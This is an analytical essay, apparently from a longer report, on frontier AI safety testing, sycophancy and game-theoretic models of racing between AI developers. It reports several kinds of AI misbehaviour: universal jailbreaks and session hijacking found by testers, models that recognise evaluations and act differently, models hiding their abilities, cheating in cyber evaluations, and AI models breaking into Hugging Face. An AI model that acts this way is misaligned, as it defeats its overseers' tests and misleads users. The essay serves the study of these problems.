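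OpenAI credits CAISI and UK AISI with improving the security of its products. According to a summary of their findings by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. Under some conditions, an attacker could take over a session and impersonate the user, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which led OpenAI to change the products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. UK AISI's testers had unusually deep access, including versions of the models that did not refuse requests, so they probably found more than an outsider with an ordinary account would have.

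These cases show that testing leads to repairs, but not how many weaknesses remain. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a better idea. The institute's experts try to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer a wide range of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They have found one for every system they have tested, but the effort required varies widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed ten minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other.

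UK AISI found little sign that safeguards improve simply because models become more capable, which would make developers' decisions matter less. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems it chooses to protect. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because that effort was not assigned at random. However, the biggest improvements came after several companies added new layers of protection, which is consistent with the institute's explanation.

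Developers also put more effort into preventing some kinds of misuse than others. A system whose safeguards against biological misuse take hours to bypass may comply with other malicious requests much sooner, partly because companies build some of their monitors for a single kind of danger. A single safety rating for a developer would hide most of this variation.

All of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they do in use. UK AISI ran an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly. In a few cases, however, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. Models can also hide their abilities when instructed to, and the institute's methods for detecting this were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all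 of its cyber capability evaluations, so even a high score may not measure the intended skill.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a decision made a model safer. Suppose a company changes its training and the rate of deception in tests falls from 40% to 5%. The fall could mean that the model became more honest, or that it became better at recognising tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased a model's awareness of being evaluated. This precaution is sensible, but it helps only to the extent that researchers can measure that awareness.

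### Release and withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its tests or its testers about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes to the training, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

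The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained of excessive flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later.

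The case is close to an experiment on release decisions, because OpenAI offered the same users two versions of one model within a few days. However, the number of people harmed is unknown, and OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment. The company accepted that releasing the update was a mistake, and said that from then on it would treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

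Competition is a poor excuse for this decision. OpenAI says it went ahead because users had responded well, and it would probably have lost very little ground to competitors by delaying a change to an existing product's personality. A company that makes an avoidable mistake under so little pressure may not do better when a delay would lose it more ground.

OpenAI could withdraw the update because it had kept the weights. With an open-weight model, users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitors. Models of similar ability can therefore carry quite different risks depending on how their developers release them. In 2026, UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute compared skill, not actual attacks, so this does not establish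 that the open models have done more damage. The developers of the closed models can still block a dangerous request or suspend an account, but nobody can do that for every copy of the open ones.

Open-weight models also limit what a careful developer can achieve. The developer's safeguards do not bind other companies, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to get it easily. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer, giving software companies time to repair flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find. If the companies do not repair them, the safeguards will only have delayed the attacks by a few months.

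## What a collective action problem is

A developer that knows how to make its models safer may decide not to, even if it and all its rivals would prefer that everyone took the extra care. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The term is narrower than its common use in arguments about AI, where people often apply it to anything that many people would have to do together. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) defines collective action itself about that broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. The remedy for a collective action problem depends on what each party expects to gain or lose.

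### From Olson's firms to a definition

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily pursue it, even if every member is rational and self-interested. Many social scientists had assumed that groups pursue shared interests just as individuals pursue private ones. One of Olson's examples is an industry of many small firms. They would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price of their product would rise. But a firm that cuts its own output barely changes the price, so it just sells less. Each firm wants the others to cut instead, so none of them does.

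Olson concluded that members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward for taking part. He thought this held even if they all agreed on the goal and how to reach it. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taxation is good evidence for it. Patriotism is a powerful motive, but Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

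Olson did not apply his thesis fully to small groups, which matters here because there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and produces benefits of 60, which the members of a group share equally. In a group of three, a member that pays the whole cost gets back 20, so it will pay even if nobody else does. In a group of twenty, it gets back only 3, so it won't. Olson expected small groups to act voluntarily, but usually to do less than would be best for them, with the largest members paying a disproportionate share of the cost.

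Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it even if no one else contributes. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might play this role for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. It also warns that they could make racing worse if they act without coordination.

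In the best-known illustration, from the economist Thomas Schelling, ice-hockey players leave off their helmets but would vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Both choices make sense if playing without a helmet gives a player a slight edge over opponents who wear theirs. When nobody wears one, the edge disappears and only the danger remains. According to the annotated reading list *Collective Action*, Olson explains the same pattern in trade unions, where workers stay away from meetings but vote overwhelmingly to make membership compulsory. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July call for tools to slow the whole frontier, but both went on releasing new models.

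The social theorist Jon Elster drew a strict definition from Schelling's work, with two conditions:

- each individual does better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does;
- each individual does better by not cooperating, "regardless of what others do".

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, keep the first condition and weaken the second, replacing Elster's phrase with "given what we expect others will do". They define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. For AI companies, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of care, and defecting means letting it fall, usually to gain speed. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else.

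The change of wording brings in cases that Elster's definition excludes. Suppose several companies would each gladly spend three months testing every model if they expected their rivals to do the same. Each expects the others to skip the tests, so they all release poorly tested models and wish they had all been more careful. Elster would not count this as a collective action problem, because testing would be the better choice for each company if the others tested. But the damage is the same, and the companies could escape it just by changing what they expect of one another.

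A drawback of the weaker definition is that whether a problem exists depends on beliefs that outsiders cannot see. A company can claim to be trapped by competition when it is merely pessimistic about its rivals, or finds it convenient to sound pessimistic. The beliefs may also be wrong. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports results suggesting that people underestimate how much difference one individual makes to a collective problem. Where this misjudgment causes the problem, accurate information might be enough to solve it.

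Some philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity separates collective action problems, which arise from conflicting interests, from coordination problems, in which people who want the same thing fail to get it because they lack information. He would probably say that the companies that are waiting for each other to test have a coordination problem. Companies that all want a common testing standard, but each want it to be their own, have both shared and conflicting interests. *Notes to The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025) classifies a game of that form as a collective action problem.

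### Three games between two companies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the differences easier to see. Suppose two companies each decide whether to be careful or fast. The invented numbers below are one company's payoffs in each case, and its rival faces the same payoffs. They include everything the company values, so a company that hates the thought of harming people would have a lower payoff for being fast.

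| Game | Both careful | Careful alone | Fast alone | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both companies are therefore fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the only one of the three games that meets Elster's definition. Trust does not help here, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 1 by being fast.

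The companies need enforcement. If being fast carries an expected penalty of more than 1, being careful becomes the better choice in every case. An inspector who catches only a quarter of offenders would have to fine them more than 4. Someone also has to pay the inspector, and each company would rather leave that to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that penalties replace one collective action problem with another, though usually a more tolerable one.

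Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes keep each other careful. Suppose each company is careful until the other is fast, and is fast from then on. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while being fast now is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), because the company gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Staying careful is at least as good if *d* is 1/3 or more. But each company has to be able to see what the other did, and there has to be a later round that matters. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

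The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one payoff. A company that is fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company that cut corners when its rival did not. Each company now does best by making the same choice as its rival. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from being fast. Being careful is the better choice if *p* is above 1/2.

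Here the companies need trust. Once both are careful, neither gains by changing, so no punishment is needed to keep them careful. But if both are fast, neither gains by changing alone, and each company's distrust of the other looks justified. A credible announcement or a look at each other's test results could move them from both being fast to both being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, sharing the same information would achieve nothing unless a penalty came with it.

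In chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, the worst outcome for both companies is that both are fast. A company that expects its rival to be fast does better to be careful and get 0 than to be fast and get −1. But if it expects the rival to be careful, it prefers to be fast and get 4. Each company therefore wants to convince the other that it will not give way, for instance by announcing a release date that would be embarrassing to miss. If both do this and neither backs down, each gets −1.

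The companies could prevent that by agreeing in advance which of them will yield. They might take turns, or the one further from finishing its tests might wait. If they take turns, they average 2 each. Without an agreement, if each is careful with probability 1/2, the level at which neither can do better by changing its odds, both will be fast a quarter of the time and they will average 1.5 each. Taking turns still leaves the public exposed to whichever company is being fast. It would be better for both to be careful, but that would require enforcement.

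With these numbers, chicken also differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff when both are fast. Persuading two companies that a careless race would be a disaster for them therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, if nothing else changes. One company then has a reason to give way, but its rival has a reason to exploit that. Warnings of catastrophe are more likely to make both companies careful if something also reduces the reward for being the only fast company.

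### When being careful pays

One condition covers all three games. A company that wants the highest expected payoff should be careful if

*p*(*R* − *T*) + (1 − *p*)(*S* − *P*) > 0

Here *p* is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Its payoff is *R* if both are careful, *S* if only it is careful, *T* if only it is fast, and *P* if both are fast. The first part compares being careful with being fast when the rival is careful, and the second part makes the same comparison when the rival is fast.

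Askell and colleagues use an equivalent condition to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each one changes a single letter.

| Factor | Change | Something that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises *p* | A rival lets outsiders check its safety tests |
| Shared upside | Raises *R* | Customers pay more for AI products they know to be safe |
| Low exposure | Raises *S* | Customers stay with a careful company whose model arrives late |
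| Low advantage | Lowers *T* | Courts make a company pay for harm it caused by rushing |
| Shared downside | Lowers *P* | A careless race would bring heavy fines on every company in it |

In the assurance game, raising *S* from 0 to 0.5 changes the condition to *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0, so the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A company that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of being careful will now be careful too, whereas before it would have been fast. If the rival knows this, it has more reason to be careful, so a modest protection for whoever goes first can change what both companies do.

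The condition weights *R* and *T* by *p*, and *S* and *P* by 1 − *p*, so which payoffs are most worth changing depends on how likely a company thinks its rival is to be careful. If it puts that chance at only 10%, raising the reward for mutual care by 1 adds 0.1 to the expected payoff from being careful, while raising the payoff for being careful alone by 1 adds 0.9. Where companies distrust each other, promises of shared gains are therefore a weak incentive, and protecting a company against the loss from holding back alone would do much more.

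People often dislike having others profit from their restraint, even when the restraint is worth it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "sucker effect". It effectively lowers *S*, so executives who feel it strongly will need more trust than they would based on the commercial figures alone.

More trust can also do harm. In a game of chicken, the condition becomes 1 − 2*p* > 0, so being careful is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/2. A company that becomes more confident that its rival will hold back has more reason to rush. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Because of it, recommending trust-building is risky without knowing which game the companies are in.

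Real companies have more than two options, and later models let them choose any level of safety. Askell and colleagues add that a company may defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. A company may also be unsure whether a rival is keeping an agreement. If it mistakes an honest delay for cheating and retaliates, cooperation can break down even though both sides wanted it.

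### Public goods, shared resources and races

The benefits at stake also differ in kind. Economists classify a good by whether suppliers can exclude people who have not paid for it, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Blomquist and colleagues give international examples of all four combinations:

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers can exclude people** | Private good, such as an oil reserve | Club good, such as a satellite network |
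| **Suppliers cannot exclude people** | Shared resource, such as fish in the ocean | Public good, such as a stable climate |

In AI, a chip is a private good, and a published method for detecting deception in models is close to a public good. The company that develops the method pays for the research, but every rival can use it. A rival that uses it without contributing anything is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on AI safety because each company pays for its own work while everyone shares the benefits. People can also contribute to a public good by holding back, as when a company delays a release that would have increased the risk to everyone.

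A collective action problem can occur without free riding. If nobody contributes, there is no shared benefit for anyone to free ride on, though the incentive that caused the failure is the same one that leads people to free ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the game of chicken as a collective action problem but not a free rider problem, because the players are not jointly producing anything.

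A shared resource is at risk of overuse. Each fishing boat gains from a larger catch, but together the boats can deplete the fish. AI resources often fit this category only partly. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that copying a dataset leaves no less of it for others, but that curating, documenting and hosting it take work that someone has to do. Similarly, a widely used safety test could be free for everyone to run and still deteriorate because nobody pays to maintain it.

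A race differs from both because the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Care takes time, so it may lose a company its place even when every competitor would benefit from everyone being careful. De Neufville (2021), in a summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a race can bring useful technology sooner. It becomes dangerous when the desire to win conflicts with the general interest in safety. The size of the first-mover advantage therefore matters. Askell and colleagues admit that they assume at least a moderate advantage, and that in many markets a company does better by entering later and learning from the leader's mistakes.

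De Neufville and Baum describe three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. Regulation can impose the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Markets work best where suppliers can exclude people who do not pay, so markets can reward a company for making its own product reliable but not for making the world safer from everyone's products. Communities can make and enforce their own rules. Ostrom found that under certain conditions, including reliable information, groups managed resources such as fisheries without state regulation or private ownership. De Neufville and Baum doubt that any one of these solutions would be enough for AI and suggest a mix, which seems right because the same companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over speed and an assurance game over testing standards.

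### Externalities and the unilateralist's curse

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. A company has too little reason to prevent such harm unless the law makes it pay. But an externality by itself is not a collective action problem for the companies that cause it, because they may be happy with the result.

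Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each company gets 3.5 when both are fast, instead of 1, while the public loses 10. Both companies are still fast, but they now prefer this to both being careful, so neither wants a rule or an agreement that requires care. Only someone outside the industry, such as a court or a legislature, could give them a reason to change. This harm to the public and a collective action problem between the companies occur together when a race leaves both the public and the companies worse off, as Askell and colleagues think could happen with AI.

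Whether a situation is a collective action problem also depends on who is in the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate change. Countries that last for centuries face a collective action problem, because they will all end up worse off if none of them restrains its emissions. Today's rich and elderly people would not gain from restraining one another, because most of the harm will fall on people who are younger or not yet born. A collective action problem for companies can also be good for everyone else. In a price war, all the sellers would gain by agreeing to stop, but their customers would lose.

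The unilateralist's curse is a different problem, and it can arise even when everyone wants the same outcome. Suppose ten developers who care only about the public good each have a similar model and are deciding whether to publish its weights. Publishing would be harmful, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial. If even one of them publishes, the harm can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty developers it is about 88%, so the problem gets worse as more developers become able to build such a model.

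None of the ten developers is racing or free riding, and penalties for harmful releases would do little to deter a developer that believes its release is harmless. Pooling their judgments would help much more. If a release required six of the ten to be in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The rule would sometimes block a beneficial release. The calculation also assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, six of them can easily be wrong at once.

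## How models of a race predict cuts to safety

In the two-company games, each company is either careful or fast, but real developers also decide how careful to be, based partly on how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and works out how careful the leading team can be and still win. Later researchers have changed the model's assumptions one at a time, which changes some of its conclusions.

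### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins the race. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

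Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader's system is safe with probability *s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

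*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is above 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 1, the highest safety level it can choose without being undercut is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* = 0.4, it can choose 0.5. At a safety level of 0.6, the follower would undercut, because it would get almost 0.4 by doing so and only 0.36 by losing. At 0.5, undercutting would get it no more than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

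The follower never wins, but its presence still determines how safe the leader is. To make the race safer, Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise to share the winnings, which should also help.

### More teams, more information and more luck

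With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader can usually afford less safety. What the teams know about each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

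| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

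In the model, a team that doesn't know its position in the race has less reason to gamble, whereas two teams that know they are level both cut safety drastically. This seems to count against sharing information about capability, but not against every kind of transparency that many people recommend for AI companies. A company could let outsiders check how it tests its AI systems without revealing how capable its next one will be, although some test results would reveal that.

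The conclusion about information also depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two states, the chance that the state with score *k*₁ beats the one with score *k*₂ is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is how decisive the race is. With a difference of 0.2 between the scores, the better state wins 55% of the time if *m* = 1 and 98% of the time if *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e* again.

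More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut to safety is more likely to decide who wins. In one high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing everyone's capability makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. Nobody has measured *m* for frontier AI, so it is unclear from the model whether companies should reveal their capabilities.

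Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had over 1,000. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but it is a poor test of the model because it concerns how many missiles the two countries built rather than how safely they built them.

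A larger lead may not always help either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger lead lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Armstrong's model leaves out the danger from a desperate laggard because it assumes that the loser can do no damage. This is a serious omission for AI, because a company that comes second can still release a dangerous model.

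### When a safety rule is worth having

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyses when a regulator should intervene. In its model, two companies go through many rounds of development, and each either always follows safety precautions or never does. Skipping precautions makes a company *v* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a company that skipped precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

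If the prize is much bigger than any earnings along the way, two careless companies do better than two careful ones when the risk *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% at *v* = 1.5. Companies that copy whatever has worked for others tend to skip precautions up to a higher limit, 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%. The companies need a rule only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because there they would all gain from being careful but tend not to be. Above 78% they are careful anyway, and below 33% a rule would hold back useful innovation.

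A regulator who does not know the risk cannot tell which range applies. Han and colleagues propose letting companies choose whether to pledge to be careful, and punishing only those that break their pledge. The punishment slows the offender down. The scheme depends on companies that are careful only with rivals that have also pledged. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises simulations in which this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing it where the risk was low.

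The proposal is attractive, but the warning about over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that only the company that took the risk loses anything in a disaster. If a disaster also cost the public as much as the prize was worth, the condition would become *v*(1 − 2*p*) > 1, and skipping precautions would be worthwhile for society only below a risk of 17%. If the harm were many times larger than the prize, almost no risk would be low enough to make a rule unnecessary. The simulations also have 100 players imitating one another over a long time, which is very different from a few frontier developers making decisions they may not be able to repeat.

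### Races without a finish line

In all of these models, the race ends when somebody wins. Frontier developers have released one leading AI system after another, and none has ended the competition. A company that falls behind in spring can lead in autumn. Two models from 2026 replace the prize with continuing profits, which rise with a company's own capability and fall with its rival's. In both, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both companies.

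*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending those profits. The company would then prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where the extra risk outweighs the extra profit. Both may keep going until disaster is certain if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or has too little trust that the other will behave rationally. Faster detection can backfire at first, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop.

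In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the leading model gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. Both companies then prefer the second outcome once the risk from getting ahead is more than about 10% a year, but that shared preference does not always stop them from racing. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace, as in an assurance game. When it is high, racing is no longer stable.

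Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk they take. Companies that make repeated decisions can use that information to check that a rival is holding back. A model with repeated decisions fits frontier developers better, unless one of them is about to gain an irreversible lead.

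In both models, companies that care only about profit sometimes restrain themselves, which is some reason for hope. But they do so to protect their own profits, so the risk of an accident that killed many people and left the industry in business would deter them much less.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. If more companies share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed. When the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well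 try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In large markets it also makes a catastrophe more likely, but in small markets it can make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm if only a few companies were racing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures the pressure to hurry in a model of three companies by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk before they accept it. Total risk here is a sum of monthly hazards, which is slightly different from a probability. If the companies decided together, they would need a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money a month later. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the danger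 that its speed creates, so it would need three times as much, or 0.75 points. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points, so the company refuses to wait unless a month removes about 8.3 points of risk.

| Case | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
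| Three companies, contest half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| One rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how decisive to make the contest so that three companies would race at that speed. The results therefore show what would follow if companies raced this hard and the danger were this great, and how much would depend on rivalry. They are not evidence that either assumption is true. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the share is 44%.

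Gan also considers a rule that makes every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The risk falls only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies respond by putting all the rest into research. They can do this because, in the model, they earn no income from customers during the race. Real developers have to pay for their data centres, so they could not move nearly as much computing power into research. Some shift of this kind is still plausible, which is a reason to doubt that rules about computing power for safety can replace rules about speed.

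In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But the model leaves out foreign rivals and treats the danger as loss of control, not misuse, so it is a weak argument for releasing dangerous models.

### Evidence from scientists and players

Competition among scientists is a real-world test of whether people cut quality to finish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules such as proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which few other fields have. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard. Hill and Stein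 estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of it. Some of it might instead arise because important structures are harder to determine well.

Teams that lose these races still get most of the citations they would have had. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If citations were all that mattered, this would roughly correspond to an *e* of 0.2 in Armstrong's model. Scientists rushed anyway, so the prediction can hold even when losers keep much of the reward. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI, because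 other scientists can redo a poor structure and those who rushed it risk little, whereas an AI company could destroy itself along with everyone else.

Simulated races are closer to the subject but have much lower stakes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game between AI companies. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe one moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Afterwards a company may lose everything, with a risk that depends on how often it was unsafe. People varied more in how they played, and the language models followed more extreme policies. If people vary this much when the incentives are identical, it also matters who runs a company, which models with identical teams cannot capture. As in Han's model, each company risks only its own winnings, so the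 game does not measure how willing players are to risk other people's lives.

### When safety costs little speed

Armstrong's scoring rule takes the same amount off a team's score for a given level of safety, whatever kind of safety it is. If safety instead takes *k* times as much off the score, a team scores *c* − *ks*, and the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of *D*/(*ke*). With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 if *k* = 1 and 0.4 if *k* = 0.5. If *k* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

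Many precautions take little time, such as filtering the training text or grading a model's work carefully during training. Skipping precautions can also hurt business. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies that do so may be found out, and then nobody uses their products. A race should therefore put the most pressure on precautions that take a lot of time and that customers cannot see. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to AGI. Safety always takes time in this model, because knowledge of how to build AGI safely accumulates at a fixed rate that neither side can raise by spending more.

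There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Competition and efficiency could both explain the change, because a company under pressure has a strong reason to automate its tests. Whether the shorter tests are worse depends on how many dangerous flaws they miss compared with the longer ones, which can't be judged from their length.

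OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the simple prediction less well. After its AI models broke into Hugging Face, it delayed some of its most important training even though its rivals were close behind. This delay is easier to explain with models like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which companies respond to visible danger, than with models in which companies choose a level of safety once and keep to it.

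## Whether frontier AI fits the definition

In July 2026 Axios described the frontier developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma. The argument that they face a collective action problem of this or any other kind has four premises:

1. All the developers would be better off if everyone took more care.
2. A developer that takes more care loses ground by doing so.
3. One developer's care is not enough to secure the benefit they all want.
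4. Nobody has authority over all of them.

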